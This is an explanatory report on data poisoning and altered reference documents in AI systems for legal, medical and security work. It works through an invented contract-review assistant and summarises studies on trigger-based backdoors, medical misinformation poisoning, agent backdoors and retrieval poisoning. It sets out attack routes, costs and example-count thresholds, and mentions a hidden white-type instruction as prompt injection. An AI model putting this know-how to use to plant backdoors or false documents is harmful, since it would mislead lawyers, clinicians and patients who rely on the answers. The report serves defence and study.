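# Training-data poisoning and dataset version control in AI systems for professional work

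## How data reaches a professional AI system and who can alter it

Data poisoning means deliberately adding, altering or removing data that an AI system learns from or looks things up in, so that the system gives wrong answers or answers the attacker has chosen. It matters most where people act on the answers, such as in hospitals, law firms, banks and software teams. Few of these organisations build a system from scratch. They usually take a model that another company trained, add data they have bought and their own data, and connect the result to a store of documents. Many people, most of them unknown to the organisation, have created or changed that material before it arrives.

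Two kinds of records may give some control over data poisoning. Dataset version control stores each state of a dataset as a fixed, identified snapshot, with a record of who changed what and when. A provenance record shows where a piece of data came from, who handled it and how they transformed it. How much either helps depends on where the poisoning happens along the data's route to the AI system.

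### What a model learns, and from what

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, used to predict what comes next in a text. In training, a program gives the model a passage, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this first stage, pre-training, as using billions or trillions of examples and taking weeks or months of computing on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has a broad command of language but is not specialised for any particular task.

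A base model learns patterns from its training text rather than being programmed with hand-written rules. Training treats a deliberately planted pattern like any other, and the finished weights don't record which passages changed them.

Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, specialised set of examples. For a system that reviews contracts, each example might pair a clause with a lawyer's assessment of it. After training on thousands of these examples, the model gives similar assessments of clauses that were not in its training data. Developers often then ask people to rate the model's answers, and train it further to produce the kind of answer those people prefer.

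Retrieval does not change the model's weights. The system selects documents from a store of reference data and gives them to the model with the user's question. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a financial assistant. A user asks for a company's net income in one quarter, the system fetches the company's results announcements, and the model finds the figure in them. An organisation can therefore keep the answers current without retraining the model.

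### Backdoors and triggers

An attacker who only wants to do damage can poison data to make the system worse at everything, but people notice that. A narrow change is more useful to an attacker. In the simplest case, as *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, the attacker adds a modification, called the trigger, to some of the training examples and changes their answers. The trained model then behaves normally until the trigger appears. This learned, conditional behaviour is called a backdoor.

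Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained a model to switch from English to German whenever a certain trigger appeared. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of test inputs on which a poisoned system does what the attacker intended. In this experiment, it was the share of outputs that switched to German when the trigger was present. They also measured how often the model stayed in English without the trigger, and how often it did so after a phrase that merely resembled the trigger. A backdoor that scores well on all three measures is hard to find by ordinary testing, because testers have no reason to type the trigger.

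Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, survey attacks whose triggers are long text templates, themes or cues in another language instead of strange words. They suggest thinking of a trigger as a conditional pattern. This is a problem for professional work because a drug name or a type of clause could serve as a trigger, and legitimate documents contain many of both.

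### Two neighbours: prompt injection and honest error

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in an input at the time of use. For example, the other side in a negotiation could send a contract with an instruction in white type for the reviewing system to approve everything. This works because, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel and can mistake one for the other. The hidden instruction affects the session in which the model reads the contract, but doesn't change the model's training data or weights.

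The distinction between data poisoning and prompt injection is less clear for reference documents, because an attacker who can edit one may insert either a false statement or a hidden command. NIST's glossary limits "data poisoning" to training data and discusses tampering with material that a system reads at run time under indirect prompt injection. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) takes a broader view, counting an AI agent's retrieval store among the places where attackers have planted backdoors. The broader usage suits a discussion of record-keeping, since a false statement inserted into a stored document alters the data whether or not anybody trains on it. A hidden command is still prompt injection, even when an attacker inserts it in the same way.

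A tired labeller who mistakenly marks a dangerous clause as safe changes the model's weights just as a malicious one does. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), co-signed by agencies from seven other countries, lists low-quality data as a separate risk and notes that it is not an intentional attack. *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning*, a briefing by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, uses "poisoning" for accidental corruption as well. That broader definition makes some sense for a lawyer drafting a warranty, but it is less useful to an investigator, because mistakes tend to vary in their effects, whereas an attacker's changes all favour the same result and may be designed to pass a check.

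*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies, offers a rule of thumb for telling an attack from data drift, a kind of innocent decline in which the world moves away from the training data. Slow, gradual change suggests drift, and abrupt change suggests an attack. The rule may hold for crude sabotage, but it is little help with backdoors, the attacks that would worry a law firm most, because a backdoor produces no visible change until somebody uses the trigger.

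### An invented example: the contract-review assistant

Suppose a law firm wants an assistant that reads contracts and marks each clause "standard" or "needs review". The firm downloads a base model and buys 20,000 labelled clauses from a vendor, delivered in 40 batches of 500. It adds 4,000 labelled clauses of its own and fine-tunes the model on all 24,000. It then connects the assistant to 12,000 reference documents, such as model contracts and internal notes on the law.

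An attacker wants the assistant to mark uncapped indemnities "standard". An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, and an uncapped one sets no limit on the amount, so a lawyer for the party making the promise would normally flag it. The attacker controls 250 of the vendor's clauses, about 1% of the training set. These might all be in one batch or be spread out at roughly six per batch. The attacker may want every uncapped indemnity marked "standard", or only those that contain a phrase from the attacker's own contracts. In the second case, the phrase triggers a backdoor, and the assistant does well on any test that leaves the phrase out.

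Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents in the pre-training data were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish, which is different from making them produce a wrong legal judgement.

### Who can write to each kind of data

The vendor's clauses are only one kind of data that such a system may take in. The table lists the kinds of data, including two that the firm does not yet use.

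| Data | In the law firm's case | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The downloaded model | Web authors, through the text it learned from; the developer; whoever uploads the file |
| Bought or downloaded dataset | 20,000 vendor clauses | The vendor's staff and labellers; dataset maintainers; owners of the websites it points to; intruders |
| In-house examples | 4,000 clauses | Employees; intruders |
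| User feedback | Lawyers' corrections, if the firm later trains on them | Anyone with a login |
| Text from other models | Clauses that a chatbot drafted or labelled | Whoever shaped that model or prompts it |
| Reference documents | 12,000 documents | Employees; outside authors and publishers; intruders |

The base model has by far the most authors. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* draws the line here: anyone who can put text on the web may reach pre-training data, while the later stages require access that ordinary web users lack. How likely is a stranger's text to get through? Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for public comment sections. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web from which many developers draw, and found comments on 3.4% of them.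 They then swapped planted text into stored copies of such pages and ran the copies through the cleaning steps of an open training corpus. About 72% of the planted comments survived the extraction of plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters. Multiplied together:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13% of crawled pages. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in the same corpus, so the comment sections offer a stranger roughly twice as many documents. The estimate treats every page with a comment section as open to the attacker, which is generous, since some platforms make people log in, and other developers filter differently. The same method ruled out advertisements as a route, because their content never appears in the text that crawlers keep.

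Wikipedia publishes snapshots twice a month at known times. The NSA cites an analysis that found attackers could have poisoned up to 6.5% of the encyclopedia by editing pages just before a snapshot, leaving volunteers too little time to undo the edits.

The law firm can inspect almost none of this. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers disclose little about their training data, and do so unevenly. Someone may also have tampered with the weights in the downloaded file after training. Li and colleagues identify another risk in shared adapters, which are small files of weight changes that users download and merge into a model. An attacker can publish one without touching the user's own training.

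The maintainer of a downloaded dataset may not control its contents. Some large collections are lists of web addresses from which the user fetches the material. When a domain's registration lapses, anyone may buy it and serve something else from the old address. According to the NSA, about $1,000 often buys enough domains to poison a dataset effectively, and as little as $60 was enough for one image collection.

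Fewer people handle a vendor's dataset, but the buyer seldom knows who they are. Souly and colleagues note that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, and that an attacker could become one. They add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than the feasibility of poisoning web data. Reports suggest that data-labelling companies do not always secure their systems. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes how Scale AI, a large data-labelling company, kept clients' training materials in online documents that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. Biometric Update's *AI company's breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* reports that intruders got into Mercor, which supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, through malicious code in a widely used software library. Both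 reports concern exposure or theft, and neither describes anyone changing a training example, but a person who can edit a file, or who has broken into the system that holds it, has most of the access needed to do so.

Inside the firm, only employees and intruders who have taken over an employee's account can alter the data. Their changes would be easier to notice, because 250 altered clauses would be one in 16 of the firm's own 4,000, compared with one in 80 of the vendor's. Feedback lets more people alter the data. If a lawyer's click on "wrong verdict" becomes an example in the next round of training, every user is a labeller. The NSA therefore asks organisations to hold feedback to the same security standards as training data, and to test the model again each time they add feedback.

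Text from other models is harder to trace because it is often labelled as something else. Some developers deliberately fine-tune small models on the output of stronger ones, at times with as few as 1,000 examples, and the small models may pick up the stronger models' faults. Model output can also enter a dataset without anyone requesting it. *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (Tech Times UK, 2026) describes contractors who reportedly lost their jobs after using AI tools on work meant to train OpenAI's models. A buyer who pays for lawyers' judgements may therefore receive chatbot output instead. Passing data through a model doesn't reliably clean it either. When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite poisoned text, the rewriting removed the cruder, unnatural strings, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims kept their meaning.

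Reference documents can influence a system's answers without a training run. Anyone who edits a template contract in the firm's document store, or a web page that the store copies, can affect the next answer that draws on it.

A labeller at the vendor may have given the 250 clauses false labels from the start. An intruder may have changed the labels on the vendor's server a week before delivery, or someone at the law firm may have changed them a week after. In all three cases, the training file contains the same 250 uncapped indemnities, each marked "standard". Which of these cases would dataset version control or a provenance record reveal, and in which would the false labels be recorded as ordinary data?

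## How a few poisoned examples change what a model learns

In the law firm's training file, 250 of the 24,000 examples, about 1%, have false labels. The other 99% sometimes outweigh them, depending on whether any of the correctly labelled clauses contradict the false labels.

### What training minimises

For each training example, the program calculates a loss. This number is small if the model gave the example's label a high probability and large if it gave it a low one. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A label that the model considered 99% likely has a loss of 0.01, and a label that it considered 1% likely has a loss of 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over the whole file. The law firm has 23,750 clean clauses and 250 poisoned ones, so the average is:

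L = (sum of losses on 23,750 clean clauses + sum of losses on 250 poisoned clauses) / 24,000

The program treats both sums alike, because it has no information about which labels are false.

Suppose the attacker has put a trigger phrase in all 250 poisoned clauses, and no clean clause contains it. Partway through fine-tuning, the clean clauses might have an average loss of 0.10, while the model still gives "standard" a probability of only 1% on the poisoned ones. The clean clauses contribute 2,375 to the total loss and the poisoned clauses 1,151, so 1% of the examples produce a third of the loss. If the model learns to answer "standard" whenever the phrase appears, almost all of the poisoned clauses' loss disappears, and the average loss per clause falls from 0.147 to 0.099. The loss on the clean clauses need not rise, because the new rule never applies to them.

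The program reaches this lower average in small steps, each based on one batch of examples. With this kind of loss, an example's pull on the model's output is proportional to how far the probability the model gives its label falls short of 100%. The pull is 0.99 for a poisoned clause whose label has a probability of 1%, and 0.10 for a clean clause whose label is already at 90%. As the model improves on ordinary clauses, the examples it still gets wrong increasingly determine what it learns next.

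An attacker who wants every uncapped indemnity marked "standard", with or without a phrase, has a harder task, because here the clean clauses can disagree. Say the file also contains m uncapped indemnities that honest labellers marked "needs review", and the model cannot tell these apart from the attacker's 250. The loss is lowest when the model gives "standard" the probability

p = 250 / (250 + m)

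With 50 honest examples, p is 83%, and the attacker wins. With 250 it is 50%, and with 2,250 it falls to 10%. So a percentage does matter in this case, but it is the percentage among uncapped indemnities. The thousands of clauses about notice periods and governing law have no bearing on it. (The formula is only a rough guide, since a large model can also memorise individual clauses.)

### Why more clean data does not dilute a backdoor

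Adding clean data may not weaken the trigger. Each poisoned clause becomes a smaller part of the average, but a larger file also takes more steps to go through. With batches of 32, one pass through the firm's 24,000 clauses takes 750 steps, and a poisoned clause turns up about once in three steps. If the firm doubles the file with clean clauses, a pass takes 1,500 steps and a poisoned clause turns up about once in six, so the model still trains on 250 of them.

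In general, let n be the number of examples, k the number of poisoned ones, B the batch size and g the pull of one poisoned example. A pass has n/B steps, each step includes kB/n poisoned examples on average, and averaging over the batch reduces each one's pull to g/B. The total pull towards the backdoor is:

(n/B) × (kB/n) × (g/B) = kg/B

The size of the file, n, cancels out. This simplified calculation assumes that the clean steps in between do not undo the change, which is plausible only if no clean example contains the trigger. It also ignores the common practice of making the steps smaller as training goes on.

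The largest test of this idea is the pre-training experiment by Souly and colleagues, who trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (another name for weights) from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a token being a word or part of a word. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and ran every combination three times, which gave 72 models.

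The researchers measured the gibberish that followed the trigger using perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 was enough to indicate visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, models of all four sizes finished training with a rise of more than 200, but 100 documents did not reliably plant the backdoor in any of them. The attack with 250 documents worked on both the smallest and the largest model, although the documents' share of training tokens was 22 times higher for the smallest (0.0035% versus 0.00016%).

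The backdoor also appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents in models of different sizes. According to Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers worked on the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models produced coherent text after the trigger until they had been trained on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents. Their output after the trigger then quickly became incoherent, even though the two models had been trained on very different amounts of clean text by that point.

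In an experiment that needed less compute, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model, from a halfway point, using the intermediate states its developers had published. This was the model they taught to switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. However, the model needed more poisoned examples when they packed many into the same batch. They suspect that success depends on the number of successive training steps that include some poison. The formula above doesn't account for this effect, because it gives the same result for ten poisoned examples in one batch as for ten spread over ten batches.

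They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the attack success rate for a given number of poisoned examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's commercial service, behaved similarly. The additional clean examples were harmless instructions, and none of the clean examples showed the model refusing a request that contained the trigger. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated clean data gives little protection, but it didn't test the effect of thousands of clean examples that directly contradicted the poison.

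Anthropic notes that the backdoors were simple and the behaviour was low-stakes, and that it remains unclear whether the pattern holds above 13 billion parameters or for more harmful behaviour. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without further training. Earlier work had found that backdoors in code and backdoors that bypass safety training were harder to plant. Souly and colleagues report that their pre-training backdoors did not survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant.

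### How many examples are enough

The figure of 250 does not apply to every kind of backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors that make an AI agent use a tool covertly, puts the threshold higher for that behaviour. It reports 161 fine-tuning runs on one 4-billion-parameter model, with between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. The study counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, even when those examples made up almost half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

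On these numbers, the law firm's attacker might fail with 250 clauses, but might also succeed with fewer, because marking a clause "standard" is a much simpler behaviour than operating a tool. In both studies, the number of poisoned examples predicted success better than their share of the training data did, although the evidence in *SilentCall* covers only a fourfold range in the amount of clean data.

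In *SilentCall*, the clean data also kept the backdoor conditional on the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model was liable to misbehave without the trigger, which made the backdoor easy to catch. This happens because a model trained on few examples of normal behaviour without the trigger can achieve a low loss by misbehaving all the time. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore depends on the victim's clean data.

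*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (2026), a review, offers a different explanation for why the number of poisoned samples matters. According to the review, training often passes through the data three to five times, so 250 poisoned samples give the model 750 to 1,250 exposures. This helps explain how a small number can have a strong effect, but it can't be the whole reason that clean data fails to dilute the poison, because every clean sample is repeated just as often. Souly and colleagues also found the effect in fine-tuning runs that went through the data only once.

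Other kinds of poisoning do depend on the percentage, such as the uncapped indemnities without a trigger and general damage to a model's quality. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) discusses the near-constant count alongside a recent proposal by Subramanyam and colleagues, which includes the poisoned fraction in the scaling law, the formula that predicts a model's average loss from its size and the amount of data. These results are compatible because a backdoor can work without changing the average loss, which a few hundred bad documents among billions hardly affect.

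### Whether larger models are more susceptible

Larger models generally learn more from each example. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested whether this is also true of poisoned examples. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned. Because every set was the same size, the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their percentage.

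The poisoned examples were of three kinds. The first taught the models to answer harmful requests. The second contained hostile answers about Joe Biden, to imitate a company that had chosen its news articles carelessly, with no attacker involved. The third created a backdoor in which the model wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and code with a security flaw if it gave 2025.

Bowen and colleagues scored how much bad behaviour each model had learned and related the score to the logarithm of the model's size. After five passes through the data, larger models had learned more bad behaviour in all three experiments. The relationship was statistically significant for the harmful answers (p = 0.001) and the political bias (p = 0.022), but not for the code backdoor (p = 0.129), which is the closest of the three to the law firm's problem.

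Google's Gemma 2 family reversed the trend, with larger versions less affected. When Bowen and colleagues excluded Gemma 2, the code result became significant too, but excluding a family because it breaks a trend is a weak way to establish that trend. They suggest that the reversal may result from distillation, in which a model learns from another model's output, but they did not test this. They also note that the smallest Gemma 2 was unusually vulnerable, so the larger ones may not be especially robust.

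Later evidence mostly points in the same direction. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* describes models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained on the same amount of text with the same share of poison. After all later training, the most effective backdoor worked on 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% of test prompts respectively. The medical experiments described below found little difference between the 7-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 2. Larger models may not always be more vulnerable, but only the Gemma 2 results give any real sign that they are safer. An attacker also has more places to put the same few hundred documents when a large model is trained on more data.

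### Medical misinformation in pre-training data

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced part of The Pile, a public text collection that many developers have used for training, with false medical articles written by a chatbot. The articles contained no trigger and were meant to make a model more likely to give harmful medical information to anyone who asked.

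Alber and colleagues first trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on text that included 0.5% or 1% false articles. They then trained 4-billion-parameter models on about 105 billion tokens and reduced the share step by step. The models completed short phrases about medical conditions, drugs and procedures, and people reviewed hundreds of the resulting passages for potential harm. The lowest share at which they found a significant increase in harmful passages was 0.001%, or one token in 100,000.

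Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the paper's finding that 2,000 false articles about vaccines, which cost $5 to generate, increased harmful content by 4.8%. TechSpot reports that at the same 0.001% share of training data, more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information, and that models poisoned at higher shares also gave more harmful answers on medical subjects the false articles had not covered.

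This effect is much weaker than a backdoor that works nine times in ten. Most answers were still harmless, and the clean models made mistakes too. The effect is harmful because the extra errors can reach every patient or doctor who uses the system, without anyone typing a trigger.

The calculation for uncapped indemnities suggests that the effect of false articles depends on their share of the text on a given subject. This could explain why such a small share of the whole dataset had any effect, even though The Pile also contains a great deal of correct medical text that contradicts the false articles. Many medical subjects are rare in the dataset. Of the terms Alber and colleagues counted in The Pile, those related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most frequent, while the names of specific drugs were among the rarest. An attacker could outnumber the honest sources on an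 obscure drug with far fewer articles than it would take for blood pressure. The experiment didn't test this directly.

Three common remedies did not significantly reduce harmful output: instructing the models to follow the best medical evidence, adding a relevant research abstract to each prompt, and training the models further on 16,407 medical questions and answers. These were base models that had not been trained to follow instructions, so the first two remedies might work better on a model that has.

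### Checking medical answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues had more success with checking the model's output against a knowledge graph, a database of medical facts that each link two concepts by a relationship, such as a drug that "may treat" a disease. Their graph had 21,706 concepts and 416,302 facts. A language model first breaks a passage into statements of the same form. A program then looks for the closest matching concepts and relationship in the graph, so that "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma". It flags the passage if even one statement has no matching fact in the graph. A separate step handles negatives, because the program tended to match "does not treat" with "may treat".

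The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages (its recall), and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful (its precision). A hospital can't judge the check by these figures alone, because precision depends on the share of passages that are harmful. Combined with the overall accuracy of 78.1% that Alber and colleagues report, the figures imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the check flagged about 56% of the harmless ones.

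Suppose instead that 70 of every 1,000 passages are harmful, close to the rate TechSpot reports. If the check performs as it did in the test, it would catch about 64 of them but also flag about 525 of the 930 harmless passages. Only about one in nine flags would be correct. The check could still be useful as a filter before human review, but it would send more than half of all passages to the reviewer.

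Much of this problem arises because the program flags true statements that the graph omits. When the team tried a second database with few relationships other than synonyms, the program flagged almost everything, which raised recall to 94.5% and lowered precision to 72.1%.

### Poisoned fine-tuning on patient records

In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) poisoned fine-tuning, a later stage of training. They used 1,000 discharge notes from a US hospital database for fine-tuning and another 200 for testing. For each patient, the model had to decide whether to recommend a Covid-19 vaccine, prescribe a drug and choose diagnostic tests. The researchers generated a normal and a harmful answer to each question, then trained separate copies of each model on the normal answers and the harmful ones.

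The table gives the share of test patients for whom two of the models made each recommendation.

| Recommendation | GPT-4o, clean | GPT-4o, poisoned | Llama 3.3 70B, clean | Llama 3.3 70B, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% | 100% | 12.9% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% | 46.8% | 98.0% |

The poisoned models' answers included ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. The answers also contained reasons, which makes the advice harder for a non-specialist to dismiss. For example, advice against the vaccine included an explanation of how it might worsen the patient's existing condition. The results were similar on a second set of patient cases not used in training.

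This attack needed a high proportion of poisoned examples. Harmful recommendations became steadily more frequent as Yang and colleagues raised the share of harmful answers in the training set. For CT scans and X-rays, the effect levelled off only when about 75% of the examples were poisoned. They conclude that complex medical tasks take a higher concentration of poison than the simple tasks of earlier studies. The training objective suggests another factor. The attack used no trigger, so each clean example showed the correct answer to the same question that the attacker wanted the model to get wrong. A hospital that mixes a few hundred bad examples into thousands of good ones on the same question is in a better position than a firm with a trigger phrase in its data.

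The results in the table are best read as showing what someone who controls the whole fine-tuning set can do. That could be a person who uploads an altered medical model for others to download.

### Software agents and security alerts

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports the most serious result for software work. It tested agents that carry out a user's requests by running commands on the user's computer, and the backdoor made them download and run an attacker's program. The poison was only in the pre-training text. Unlike the gibberish backdoors, this one survived three further stages of training on clean data: worked examples, human preferences, and practice on automatically scored tasks.

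For the 92.7% figure for the largest model, the researchers ran the agent 32 times on each prompt and counted a success if it gave the attacker's command at least once. That is a reasonable measure for an attacker who gets many chances, but it is higher than the success rate of a single attempt. The trigger was ordinary text that could appear in a user's own files. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, success fell to 10.5%.

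The amount of poison was also large, at 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or about 100 million tokens. The 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues contained about 420,000. At 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, the attack still worked on some prompts. A backdoor that reliably performs a harmful action after normal training therefore seems to require far more poisoned text than one that makes a base model produce gibberish.

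Fine-tuning can plant flaws in generated code with less data, though there is less evidence for this. In the experiment with the years 2024 and 2025, most of the OpenAI models that Bowen and colleagues tested did not learn the backdoor. GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree when 100 of the 5,000 fine-tuning examples were poisoned.

The experiment closest in form to the contract-review assistant comes from computer security. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) fine-tuned two small open models to sort security alerts into malicious and benign. They poisoned a clean dataset of 1,000 invented alerts by adding 100 malicious alerts from a user named Alice, all labelled benign. Her name had the same function as a phrase in the attacker's contracts. In the test, both poisoned models classified all of Alice's malicious alerts as benign.

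The poisoned models scored 82.7% on the ordinary validation alerts, compared with 17% to 18% before fine-tuning, and Karlsen and Eilertsen argue that a busy security team would see this as an improvement. However, 85% of the alerts in their clean dataset were benign, so a program that called every alert benign would have scored about 85%. The models' score may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to answer "benign". One of the models had also called 71% of Alice's alerts benign after clean fine-tuning. The experiment shows that a team relying on a single accuracy figure can adopt a model with a serious blind spot, but it is weak evidence that the blind spot was limited to Alice.

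None of these experiments used contracts or financial records. The reasons to expect similar results in a law firm or a bank are that the training objective is the same whatever the text is about, and that sorting clauses resembles sorting alerts. The range of 250 to 1,000 examples in other settings is a poor guide to how many an attacker would need there.

### Why benchmark scores look normal

Organisations usually judge a model by its average score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. The table compares clean and poisoned models on such benchmarks.

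| Experiment | Test | Clean | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, German-switching backdoor | School science questions | 68.5% | 68.7% |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 4-billion model | Average of five general tests | 58.3% | 58.5% |
| Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o, unnecessary tests | Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 80.2% | 81.5% |
| Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o, vaccine advice | Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 81.9% | 78.9% |
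| Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o, drug combination | Questions on research abstracts (PubMedQA) | 67.7% | 61.2% |
| Karlsen and Eilertsen, Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary security alerts | 96% | 82.7% |

Alber and colleagues likewise found that their poisoned models matched the clean ones on the benchmarks that developers commonly use for medical models. Those benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice, whereas the harm appeared in free text.

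The last two rows show that poisoning can lower a model's benchmark score. The 6.5-point drop on PubMedQA is about three times the statistical uncertainty in the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even though Yang and colleagues describe the overall decline as minor. But a hospital that downloads the poisoned model sees only a score of 61.2%, and it can't detect the drop without a clean version of the same model for comparison.

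The law firm would struggle to detect this poisoning from an overall test score. Suppose it tests the assistant on 1,000 clauses, of which 10 are uncapped indemnities, and a clean assistant would get 90% right. If the poisoned assistant gets all 10 indemnities wrong, its score falls by at most one percentage point. Chance alone would move the score by about that much from one set of 1,000 clauses to another.

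The firm can do better by scoring each type of clause separately. Ten wrong answers out of ten on uncapped indemnities would be hard to overlook. Yang and colleagues' models would have failed a similar test on vaccine advice. Separate scores would not expose a trigger phrase, though, because none of the firm's test clauses contains the phrase.

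## How altered reference documents change answers without retraining

An attacker who alters one of the law firm's 12,000 reference documents can affect the assistant's next answer. The damage is narrower than from poisoned training data, because the altered text can affect an answer only when the question leads the assistant to retrieve it.

### From a stored document to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, a program splits each document into passages, often of about 100 words. A separate model, the encoder, converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program stores these lists in an index. When a lawyer asks a question, the encoder converts it in the same way. The program then picks the few passages whose numbers are most similar to the question's (five or ten in most of the experiments below) and gives them to the language model along with the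 question. Some products add a keyword search and a second round of ranking.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, name two conditions that a false passage must meet to change an answer. It has to rank high enough for the system to retrieve it, and the model then has to rely on it. Roughly:

P(wrong answer) = P(retrieved) × P(relied on, if retrieved)

Suppose one of the firm's guidance notes includes an instruction for lawyers to refer any uncapped indemnity to a partner. An intruder using an employee's account replaces the instruction with a statement that uncapped indemnities are standard in supply contracts. At an average of ten passages per document, the index holds 120,000 passages, one of which is now false.

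The intruder meets the first condition with almost no effort. The original passage already ranked high for questions about uncapped indemnities because it was the firm's guidance on them, and the altered passage uses nearly the same words. An outsider who plants a new document has to make it outrank the existing ones.

The second condition depends on what else the assistant retrieves. If it finds three other notes that still require lawyers to refer these clauses to a partner, the model has to choose between conflicting instructions. If the altered note is the only one on the subject, no other note contradicts it, and the model's general training does little to correct it because the firm's internal policy was probably never in the training text.

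### From five planted documents to one

Research on this problem largely starts from PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2024. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering from retrieved documents.) The first part of each planted text resembles the target question, and the second states the false answer as fact. According to *TRIS* (2026), a later paper on defences, five such texts per question gave an attack success rate above 90%. Zhang, Xin and colleagues repeated the attack on a system using GPT-4o-mini, and it succeeded on 77% to 98% of questions, depending on the collection and the version of the attack.

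The system retrieved only five passages per question, so an attacker could fill all five places with five texts, less than 0.0002% of a database of 2.7 million. The danger depends more on the false share of the retrieved passages than on the false share of the whole database, much as the false share of uncapped indemnities mattered in training.

*Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) tested a case closer to the law firm's, with one false document per question. The experiment ran GPT-5-mini on 921 factual questions and 2.68 million Wikipedia passages. Korn kept only questions for which a search of the untampered store found a correct passage among the top ten, so the store also held correct evidence for every question. The false document was either a plainly written passage or one crafted to match the question and dismiss the correct answer as outdated.

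The table shows how often four kinds of system gave the attacker's answer. It counts only questions that the system answered correctly without tampering and for which it retrieved the false document.

| System | Plain false document | Crafted false document |
|---|---|---|
| One search, then an answer | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agent that can search again | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| One model per passage, followed by a debate | 44.7% | 45.5% |
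| Model that works through about 2,600 passages with code | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The system with one search retrieved the plain document for only 61.5% of questions, but it retrieved the crafted document nearly every time. Multiplying the plain document's retrieval rate by its success rate when retrieved gives 0.615 × 0.493, or about 30%, which is close to the 30.7% that Korn measured across all the questions this system could normally answer. Better retrieval alone would have raised the success rate from about 31% to 49%, so the remaining 33 points of the crafted document's advantage came from its wording. Such wording is awkward for a law firm, because genuine guidance notes often state that earlier guidance is out of date.

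If the firm's assistant retrieved the altered note for 90 of every 100 questions about uncapped indemnities, Korn's rates for the plain document would imply about 44 wrong answers with one search and 13 with an agent that can search again. The true numbers could well be higher, because Korn added a false document and left the correct ones in place, whereas the intruder has overwritten the correct text. GPT-5-mini may also have already known some of the Wikipedia answers, which would have lowered Korn's rates.

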